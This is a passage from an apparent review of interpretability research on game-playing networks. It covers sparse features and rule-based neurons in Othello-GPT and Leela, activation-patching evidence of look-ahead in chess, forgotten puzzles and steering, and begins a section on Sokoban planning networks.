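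*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites a discouraging early result, a 2024 report in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. Linear probes do far better on Othello-GPT, so the information was probably there. One likely reason for the failure is that the contents of the board are not sparse. Halfway through a game there are more than 30 discs, and a dictionary with one feature per disc would need all of those features active at once. The sparsity penalty instead favours features for common groups of discs. A test that looks for one feature per square misses these group features, even if several of them together would identify the disc.

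*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) gives a more favourable account of SAEs on Othello-GPT. The early layers contained features for fixed properties such as the edges of the board, and deeper layers had features for discs that change colour. The study concludes that SAEs separate the parts of a representation better than linear probes, which mainly detect features that help with classification. However, the two methods test different things, and an SAE can learn many sensible features but still miss most of a particular set of concepts.

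Poupart adapted sparse autoencoders to look for plans in an older, convolutional version of Leela. Each example combined a position with a later one, reached by either a good or a poor line of play. The training objective pushed what the two lines had in common into one group of features and their differences into another. The method was only modestly successful. A linear probe on the second group distinguished good lines from poor ones with an F1 of 0.57, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Some hand-picked features seemed to concern the safety of pieces or threats by rooks, but others responded mainly to the square a1 or to a single line of play.

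### Rules for neurons in Othello-GPT

Single units can sometimes be labelled with a logical rule. The 2024 analysis that described Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics had found neurons that activate under simple conditions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automated the search. For each neuron in the MLPs, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs that this move flipped. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether E2 holds one of the opponent's discs. The paths that end in high activation give a rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)". Such a rule can describe even a polysemantic neuron, as long as each thing the neuron responds to is simple.

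In layer 5, the sixth of eight, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45 per cent. Linear models with a sparsity penalty and a standard rule-learning program both did worse. Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. Accuracy fell sharply when they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activation, especially in layers 5 and 6.

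A more specific test asked whether a neuron does what its rule suggests. A move to H3, for example, may be legal because of discs along a diagonal or because of discs along a row. If a set of neurons detects the diagonal pattern, removing them should make the network less likely to predict H3 when the diagonal makes it legal, and have little effect when only the row does. The researchers ran this comparison for all 60 playable squares over 500 games. These are the results for the 48 squares away from the centre:

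| Effect of removing the neurons | Move legal through their pattern | Move legal through the control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The control uses the same move and neurons, so general damage can't explain the difference. The rules therefore describe something the neurons contribute. Still, in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise the pattern. The effect was less specific for squares next to the centre.

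A rule that describes when a neuron is active also doesn't show what the neuron does. Of the four neurons whose activity best matched "G2 was flipped", two updated the board representation to give G2 to the opponent, while the other two did different things related to G2. Labeling neurons by activity alone would assign all four to the same concept.

Zhang used decision trees to describe sparse features in a small six-layer transformer trained on random games of 6×6 Othello. For each layer, Zhang trained a transcoder and an SAE, each with 8,192 features. The trees used up to ten questions about some 700 properties of the position and earlier moves. In the first layer, 58.1 per cent of the transcoder features that Zhang analysed had a rule with an F1 above 0.99, compared with 1.8 per cent in the last layer. For the SAEs, the share fell from 35.8 to 6.8 per cent.

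How steep the decline looks depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the transcoders' share falls from 85 per cent in the first layer to 49 per cent in the fourth, then rises to 71 per cent in the last. But Zhang admits that most of the rules for the last layer are too long for people to really understand. A rule with ten conditions may predict a feature well without corresponding to any concept a player has.

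A rule that fits a feature perfectly may not be the only one that does. Zhang labels one feature "the sequence does not contain position 8", as if it recorded the history of the game. But players never remove discs in Othello, so apart from the four starting squares, a square is empty exactly when no one has played there. The feature could equally be called "square 8 is empty". The two labels agree in every legal game, so data from such games cannot distinguish between them.

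Zhang also tested some features by changing their activations. One experiment swapped the activations of two first-layer features, one labelled as representing a latest move to square 32 and the other a latest move to square 18. The real move was to square 32. After the swap, the probability of replies legal only after that move fell from 12.7 to 0.2 per cent, while the probability of a reply legal only after a move to square 18 rose from 0.05 to 14.1 per cent. These results strongly support both labels, although all six of Zhang's experiments come from a single game.

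Some of the complexity in the features without good rules may come from the transcoders rather than the network. Zhang argues that these features reflect the network itself, because predictions stay almost as accurate when a transcoder replaces an MLP. That accuracy does not establish this, because Zhang trained the transcoders to preserve the network's predictions, and a transcoder could do that with different intermediate steps from the MLP's.

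### Sparse features in a Leela transformer

Othello-GPT only has to find legal moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied sparse features to BT4, a version of Leela that plays very good chess. BT4 has 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square, and they used it without search. They also decomposed its attention layers, which earlier work on sparse features had mostly left out. This matters because attention is the only way BT4 can move information between squares.

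Their attention features resemble very small attention heads. The activation of such a feature on square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij}\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is how much attention square $i$ pays to square $j$, and $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_j$ is the single number that the feature reads from square $j$. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributed, so a researcher can trace an activation on h7 back to, say, a bishop on d3.

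Each layer has 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 attention features, with 30 of each active per square. Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored samples of these features and of raw MLP neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The players did not know whether they were looking at a transcoder feature or a neuron. They could see where each attention feature was active but not where its information came from, which probably lowered the score for attention features.

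The large gap between 4.15 and 2.05 supports the idea that BT4's neurons are polysemantic. But consistency is a modest standard, because a feature can respond to the same kind of square every time without matching a concept that players use or affecting the move. The features also miss part of the computation, although they account for more than 60 per cent of the variance in the output of every module they replace.

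To find the features behind a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn and measure how much the move's probability changes. They keep the 200 features with the largest effects, remove these one at a time, and draw an arrow from each to any later feature whose activation changes by more than a tenth. They call the result a reasoning pathway. The top two moves in a typical position share about 13 of their 100 most influential features, compared with about three when BT4 strongly prefers one move. Part of this separation probably comes from the policy head, which scores a move using only the square it starts from and the square it goes to.

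### A mate in one

BT4 solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles, so Lin and colleagues looked closely at a position where it ranks another move above the mate. White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a rook on f7, a knight on g7 and a pawn on h7. White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7). The bishop protects the queen there, and the knight blocks the rook from recapturing. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for taking the knight with the f6 pawn (fxg7) and 26.1 per cent for moving the queen to d7.

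The mate depends on the bishop's control of h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from d3 to h7, and in other positions they respond to squares that a bishop can reach. When the researchers cut the connection from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of Qxh7 fell from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. The researchers suggest that the effect was small because many features across the layers do the same job and compensate for one another. The three features' directions are very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

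A stronger intervention, which subtracted the features' contributions twice instead of once, reduced the probability to 0.7 per cent. This confirms that later layers are sensitive to these directions, but it makes the contributions negative, a state that the features could hardly produce in normal play. The result of subtracting them once is a better guide to what the three features contribute.

The test of the rook is more convincing. One first-layer feature marks squares that an opposing rook protects along its row. In this position it is active on g7 but not on h7, because the knight blocks the rook. The researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn. The probability of Qxh7 dropped to 9.3 per cent, and several later features on h7 that respond to queen attacks weakened or switched off. A player who wrongly believed that the rook protected h7 would also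 reject the move, so the feature matches the concept in its effect as well as in when it is active. Copying a similarly strong but unrelated feature to h7 would show how much of the drop comes from any disturbance to that square.

The third experiment looks for the cause of BT4's hesitation. If White's pawn on g2 is missing from the board, the probability of Qxh7 jumps to 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing the feature that detects it on g2 has almost the same effect:

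| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn feature removed on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7 (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

An experiment on a single feature can hardly come closer than this to showing that the feature stands for a particular pawn. The label "own pawn" also has 100 per cent precision and recall.

The explanation for the pawn's influence is much weaker. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn leads BT4 to overvalue its defence, since it protects the queen on h3 and shields the king from a rook. Removing the pawn feature reduced a later feature for queen exchanges by 37 per cent, and that feature tends to be more active when the queen has protection. But suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of Qxh7 by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with almost 62 for removing the pawn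 feature. An experiment on the supposed threat to the king lowered the probability of fxg7 by about three points. The researchers say that these results establish a causal chain from overvalued defence to missed mate. The results do show links in the proposed direction, but those links account for only a small part of the effect.

### Accurate labels that cover little

Inspecting features one by one leaves a lot of room for wishful labelling. Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a rule for each of 21 features and checked it on a sample of activations:

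| Label | Layer (from 0) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Piece that the player's pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Target square of the predicted move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as the player's king's | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
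| Source square of the predicted move | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Take the source-square feature in the last row. It is a transcoder feature in the last layer that tends to be active on the square the predicted move starts from. A thousand positions have 64,000 squares, and exactly 1,000 of them are source squares. With the reported precision and recall, the counts would be roughly as follows:

| | Source square | Any other square |
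|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 17 | 2 |
| Feature inactive | 983 | 62,998 |

When this feature is active, the label is right 88 per cent of the time, whereas a randomly chosen square would be a source square only 1.6 per cent of the time. Yet the feature is inactive for 983 of the 1,000 moves, and its F1 is about 0.03. The label "source square" alone would therefore mislead readers into expecting the feature to be active in every position, and perhaps into expecting its removal to disrupt every move.

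Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one broad concept among many narrow features. One feature might respond to the source squares of rook moves in endgames and another to those of pawn captures, though these examples are invented because the researchers did not identify the narrower condition. A large dictionary with few active features encourages splitting, since one narrow feature can replace two broader ones. A related problem is absorption. For example, a dictionary might contain a general source-square feature and another for queens that are about to move. If the queen feature's direction already includes "source square", the general feature can stay inactive for queen moves, which leaves gaps in its activity that no chess concept would explain.

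Splitting is a plausible and testable explanation. If many features divide the concept between them, all the source-square features together should have high recall. If this feature responds to something narrower, a more specific label should raise its recall without lowering its precision. Until someone finds that label, "source square" describes what the feature's activations have in common but not what makes it active. A set of features that divides a concept would score low on Karvonen and colleagues' coverage metric but might score well on their board reconstruction metric.

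Precision also has to be judged against how common the label is. Half the squares on the board have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active on random squares would reach 50 per cent precision for that label. Mate threats are much rarer, so 67 per cent is impressive, although a third of the activations still don't fit. Some of those errors may arise because the researchers counted a feature as active wherever it exceeded 10 per cent of its maximum, so fairly weak activations counted as much as strong ones. A higher cut-off would probably raise precision and lower recall.

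The researchers selected the 21 features from about 490,000 because they were interpretable. The table shows that BT4 has features close to some human concepts, but not how common such features are.

### The strongest examples

Monroe and colleagues dealt with this selection problem more directly when they examined Maia-3, their network that predicts human moves. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own. If $\mathbf{A}_i$ holds the feature activations in layer $i$, the imitated output of layer $j$ is

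$$\hat{\mathbf{Y}}_j = \sum_{i \le j}\left(\mathbf{A}_i W_{i \to j} + \mathbf{b}_{i \to j}\right).$$

The dictionary has 8,192 features and covers the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers. The researchers described the first 20 features from each layer instead of choosing the best ones. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample.

Many of the descriptions would make sense to any club player, such as an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank, an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, or a square where a knight can give check. Others are very specific, such as an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends. Of the 38 descriptions the paper prints, six read "not interpretable" and a seventh "not fully interpretable". Two more name alternatives with no obvious connection, such as a rook in the corner or a possible move by a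 central pawn, so some of these sparse features still look polysemantic.

About three quarters of the printed descriptions therefore give a feature a single readable meaning. That figure applies only to these two layers, which the researchers chose partly because early tests suggested they were the easiest to interpret. Zhang's results are a reason to expect a lower share in the last layers. Maia-3 could also have learned some of its concepts by imitating human players.

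The descriptions are also weak because they rest on the positions where each feature was most active. Poupart likewise illustrated features with boards from the 16 strongest examples. If a feature is active on 10,000 squares, 16 examples are 0.16 per cent of its activations. All 16 might show a rook threat while the weaker activations follow some other pattern. The strongest examples also can't be used to measure recall, because they don't include the rook threats that the feature missed.

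Looking only at a feature's strongest activations also makes it seem more like a yes-or-no concept than it is. For example, in positions where BT4's queen-exchange feature is active, its activation strength has a correlation of 0.52 with whether the player's queen is protected. The feature seems to encode both the presence of an exchange and how safe it is. Anyone who saw only the strongest activations would mostly see protected queens and could easily take protection to be part of the definition.

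A fairer sample would include weak, medium and strong activations, and positions that fit the label but do not activate the feature. Decision trees come closer to this because they use a neuron's full range of activity. Lin and colleagues' rule checks also go well beyond the strongest examples, but a person must write each rule. Lin and colleagues report that language models still struggle to label these features reliably, even when given the board and the squares where a feature is active.

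## Interventions on look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Look-ahead is computation inside a network about later moves, such as working out that if the knight goes to a certain square, a pawn has to take it, and then the rook gives mate. The finding that mate threats can be decoded from AlphaZero's network hinted at look-ahead, and in 2024 Jenner and colleagues reported causal evidence of it in Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used only the policy head, without tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen in a single pass through the network's 15 layers.

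### One puzzle, square by square

In Jenner and colleagues' running example, White's only winning move is knight to g6 (Ng6). Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then mates by moving the rook from d4 to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. This line is the principal variation, the best play for both sides.

Activation patching can show where Leela holds the information that makes Ng6 a good move. It requires a second, "corrupted" position, which differs from the puzzle by one small change that spoils the solution. In this example the change is on h6, which lies on the file along which the rook would give mate. The procedure is as follows:

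1. Run Leela on the puzzle and record the probability of Ng6.
2. Run it on the corrupted position and save the 768 numbers for every square after every layer.
3. Run it on the puzzle again, but at one layer overwrite one square's numbers with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and see how far the probability of Ng6 has fallen.

Repeating this for 64 squares and 15 layers takes 960 runs per puzzle. In the early layers, only the patch on h6 has much effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the patch on g6 has the largest effect, because the policy head scores a move from the numbers on its source and target squares. In the middle layers, the largest effect comes from h4, where the rook will land two moves later. By these layers, the consequences of the change on h6 have reached h4, and the later layers depend on the information there to choose Ng6.

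### The average over 22,500 puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. To find positions that are hard to judge from general patterns, they used a much weaker version of Leela as a filter. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave none of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent, while Leela gave each of them at least 50 per cent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, which ensured that the line was forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

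A program also used the weak network to choose the corruptions. It tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, and kept changes that pushed Leela's probability for the right move below 10 per cent but hardly affected the weak network. A new pawn that attacks g6 would affect both networks and so reveal little about look-ahead.

The team measured each effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A probability of 50 per cent has log odds of 0, so it would fall to

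$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.88}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 6.55} \approx 0.13.$$

For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted one and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. Picking the largest of 61 effects favours the comparison squares, so the difference is convincing.

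The square of the second move, the opponent's reply, showed no similar effect. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best answer doesn't make the first move look worse.

The filter kept only one puzzle in forty, so these numbers apply only to difficult tactical positions that Leela gets right. It also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, usually capturing the piece there. The effects are noticeably weaker when the reply lands on a different square. Jenner and colleagues present the result as an existence proof and say that Leela may not use look-ahead in every position.

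### Attention heads that connect the moves

The information must travel from h4 to g6 through attention. Each head has 64×64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information each square takes from each other square. When the heads were patched one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12, counting from 0) had by far the largest average effect.

They then set a single weight in this head to zero, the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the example, this cuts the link from h4 to g6. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The drop is large for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights, but it was smaller in most puzzles, and L12H12 can't be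 the only route for this information.

Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. They also looked for heads that compute the consequences of a later move. From the attention patterns of the model's 360 heads, they identified 22 that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, the team blocked all information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece being moved, except to the square the piece comes from. They used only puzzles whose solution continues after the third move, so that there were consequences left to compute.

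The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. Such heads are partly a result of Leela's design, but the experiment also shows that the network depends on them at a square the piece has not yet reached.

### Reading off the third move

The last piece of evidence is a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the target square $t_1$ of the first move, it scores every square $y$ as a possible target of the third:

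$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(\mathbf{h}_y^\top U^\top V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_y$ holds the activations on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece comes from. Accuracy reached 92 per cent after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of Leela. (Jenner and colleagues give this figure for predicting the third move, and their plot shows it for the target square.)

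Outperforming a probe on an untrained copy of Leela is weak evidence of look-ahead, because a trained network represents attacks, pins and weak squares around the king, and a probe could use these to guess a likely follow-up even if Leela does not compute one. The probe's 92 per cent accuracy therefore means little without the interventions, which show that activations on the same square affect the choice of the first move.

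### Look-ahead without search

Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela represents the best line, not whether it compares several, so their results don't show that it searches. They also don't explain precisely how the look-ahead works. The network might follow the line step by step, or it might have learned from thousands of similar combinations in training that a knight sacrifice next to the king goes with a particular rook move.

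Jenner and colleagues note that this version of Leela learned from the recorded searches of an earlier model, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer BT4 network. A network trained this way has to predict what a search would conclude, so it has a reason to learn any method that helps. It can make that prediction without repeating the search, and with 15 layers it could hardly repeat hundreds of simulated lines one after another.

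### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The results depended heavily on the kind of puzzle, so Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares where the pieces land, numbering each square in the order it first appears. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves go to the same square and the third goes to a different one. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves go to different squares.

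Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most groups of puzzles, but by very different amounts. The size of the effect depended on the last three of the five moves:

| Group | The last three moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent lands where the solver just moved, and the solver then moves elsewhere | strong |
| 11234 | All three go to different squares | moderate |
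| 11233 | The solver lands where the opponent just moved | barely visible |

The third move followed the same order, and the seventh roughly did too. Cruz interprets this as evidence that Leela processes moves at different distances with similar mechanisms. The seventh move appears to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network.

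The heads also specialise. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, is more active when there is no mate. In 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. The network therefore probably has several look-ahead mechanisms, and the well-studied one handles forcing sacrifices. Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had no strong direct effect.

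Cruz also addressed the question of search more directly, using positions where Leela gives each of two moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each move had to lead to its own clear continuation, with no mate in the main line. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other.

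This is good evidence that Leela processes the continuations of both moves, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The policy head scores each move separately, and softmax then makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a patch that lowers the score of B raises the probability of A even if no component compares the two lines. In puzzles where both lines had the pattern that L12H12 responds to, this head carried information separately within each line. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that two candidate moves in BT4 rely largely on different sparse features. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or does sophisticated pattern matching, and proposes testing Leela on chess with slightly changed rules.

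### The logit lens

These studies all used puzzles that Leela solves or nearly solves. Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) examined puzzles it gets wrong. They used the logit lens, a technique first developed for language models, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer.

Leela's design makes this slightly awkward. In each layer, the activations $\mathbf{h}$ go through two steps,

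$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha\mathbf{h} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathbf{h})\big), \qquad \mathbf{h}'' = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha\mathbf{h}' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}')\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and LN rescales the numbers on each square. To read layer 6, for example, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the rescaling, because the policy head expects numbers on that scale. They then pass all 64 squares to the unchanged policy head.

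The later layers always run in normal play, so a reading of this kind is not a decision the network makes. The readings still make sense as chess. Early ones favour captures, and the playing strength of the readings improves with depth. Other versions of the technique train an extra component to match the final output. Sandmann and colleagues avoided these because the training would hide any disagreement between the middle of the network and its output, which they wanted to study.

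### Forgotten puzzles

They found many such disagreements. In one puzzle, Black can mate in two by sacrificing the queen on f1 (Qxf1+), and every other move loses. These are the probabilities of four moves at several depths:

| Move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+ (mates in two) | 0.5% | 45.7% | 47.9% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Qxh2+ | 0.5% | 23.8% | 31.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
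| Qc8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Qd7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

At layer 12 the solution is far ahead, but two layers later the network ranks a quiet queen retreat above it. Sandmann and colleagues call this a forgotten puzzle, meaning one where the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to find the rest of the solution when given the first move. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The same pattern appeared in several other Leela networks of different sizes.

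The definition is broad: in the example, Qxf1+ is already the top move at layer 0, where it can hardly be the result of look-ahead. Early layers rank captures highly, and the right move is a capture in 77.9 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Some intermediate "solutions" must therefore be correct by luck, so the team needed separate evidence that look-ahead was involved.

They repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle layers. By the team's criterion, based on patching random squares, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles they could test this way. The probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In the example, zeroing the one weight in L12H12 reduced the probability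 of Qxf1+ from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so even the small probability left in the output comes largely from look-ahead.

A stricter test used 2,068 of these puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the network still ranked the right move first just before the last layer. Cutting the L12H12 weight knocked the move out of first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent for cutting all the head's other weights. Also cutting the corresponding weight in another head, L13H3, raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 per cent. Because the information can take other routes, these figures are lower bounds on how often the intermediate solutions depend on look-ahead, but many of those solutions may not depend on it.

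### Having a solution and playing it

Researchers usually use activation patching and ablation to show that a network uses a piece of information. By that test, Leela uses the follow-up in forgotten puzzles, because removing that information changes the probability of the right move. Yet Leela plays a different move, so information can affect a move's probability without determining which move Leela chooses. Someone who saw only the patching results would expect Leela to find the mate in two, while someone who saw only its play would conclude that it can't see two moves ahead.

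It is less certain how much of the solution Leela has before the last layer. Its value head gives an average winning chance of 21.6 per cent in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0 per cent in the solved ones. After the right move is played, the estimate for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6 per cent. In the mate in two, it rises from 1.4 to 99.8 per cent. Evaluating the position after each legal move would therefore be enough to find the mate, but the network doesn't do this internally.

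Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the value head's training, which teaches it to predict results given the moves Leela is likely to play. They averaged its estimates after every legal move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities, and got 23.0 per cent, which is close to the direct figure and supports their explanation. Leela may also have computed enough of the line to favour the right move without having established that it wins.

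A flawed training target could have produced the same errors, since the policy head learned to imitate searches, not to solve puzzles. To check, the team ran the search used to generate Leela's training data on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average and ranked it first in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, Leela would have learned to play the solution. With enough search, the full engine finds the solutions to forgotten puzzles.

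### Steering away from safe play

Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, although the solution is usually a check or a capture and involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. In 63.4 per cent of the puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so in those cases the final MLP causes the switch to a wrong move.

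To measure such preferences, they took concepts from Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats, and calculated how a layer's choice of moves would change each concept $c$:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s'_m) - c(s)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ in the logit-lens reading of layer $\ell$, $s$ is the position and $s'_m$ is the position after the move. If a layer gives 60 per cent to a move that adds 20 points of king safety and 40 per cent to one that subtracts 10, its preference for king safety is $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 10 = 8$. Unlike a probe score, this number measures whether the moves a layer favours raise or lower the concept's score. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect Leela's own king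 and reduce the opponent's threats.

To steer the network, the team then worked out which change in the activations would most increase a given preference in the final output. They averaged this change over all squares and positions and added a multiple of the result to every square. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, using a change at layer 13 half as long as a typical activation vector. With this setting, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that overlapped with the puzzles used to choose the setting. On 10,000 general puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent.

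Steering in random directions helped much less, so the result is not a side effect of disturbing the network. Puzzles also reward aggression, so any push towards checks and sacrifices might help, whether or not Leela had computed the solution. However, steering recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and only 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering with three of the four safety-related concepts also worked better than predicted from how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. The fourth, own king safety, was only slightly above the prediction.

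The comparison is imperfect because puzzles that no layer solves are probably harder in other ways too. The second figure also shows that steering does more than restore forgotten solutions. There is still good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, especially since steering at layer 2 had most of its effect in the final layer, where it weakened the override. Nobody has yet traced how that layer implements the preference. The result also doesn't mean that Leela would play better if it were always steered this way, because ordinary games contain far fewer winning sacrifices than puzzle collections.

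### Knight forks at different skill settings

Sandmann and colleagues found that different layers of one network favour different moves. In September 2026, Litman reported that the heads that matter for a knight fork in Maia-3 lie deeper at higher rating settings, which shows that the layers a move depends on can change with an input.

Litman measured this on 500 forks that attack the king and queen at once, at 19 ratings. If $m_\ell$ is the total change in the fork's score from removing the heads in layer $\ell$ one at a time, their average depth is

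$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

In the 368 positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating, this depth increased at each of the 18 steps. The total increase was 0.88 layers, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

Part of the shift is not specific to forks. Quiet moves also came to depend on deeper heads, and so did blunders, by 0.32 layers in the knight positions. Because blunders became less likely as the rating rose, growing confidence in a good move can't explain this part of the shift. In the full set of 500 positions, knight forks shifted by about half a layer more than the best alternative move.

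The average depth can change even if nothing in the network moves to a different layer. Suppose heads in layer 2 contribute 3 units and heads in layer 6 contribute 1, for an average depth of 3. If the layer 6 contribution grows to 3 units and the layer 2 contribution stays the same, the average becomes 4. This is roughly what happened with knight forks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, while two deeper heads, L5H2 and L7H12, grew four to eight times stronger and ended up with 30 per cent of the total effect. L5H2 attends along knight moves, much like the piece-movement heads in Leela. Litman suggests that the early head does something simple that all forks need, while the deeper ones add calculations specific to the knight, but he hasn't yet established what they compute. In a study at a rating of 700 alone, these two deeper heads would have seemed far less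 important.

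## Interventions in Sokoban, maze and video-game networks

The patching experiments on Leela don't show whether the network follows a line of play move by move or recognises a familiar combination. Sokoban is better suited to studying step-by-step planning. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid with walls, and can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. There is no opponent, every move has a predictable result, and a solution can take dozens of moves.

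### A Sokoban network without a planner

Most of this research uses the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an architecture that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its training is model-free, so the network has no built-in way to predict what a push will do, and no search runs on top of it. It learns from rewards, typically 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step.

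Unlike Leela, the DRC has a memory. Each of its three layers keeps 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the board. A layer updates its memory $c$ and its output $h$ as follows:

$$c^{n} = f \odot c^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad h^{n} = o \odot \tanh(c^{n}).$$

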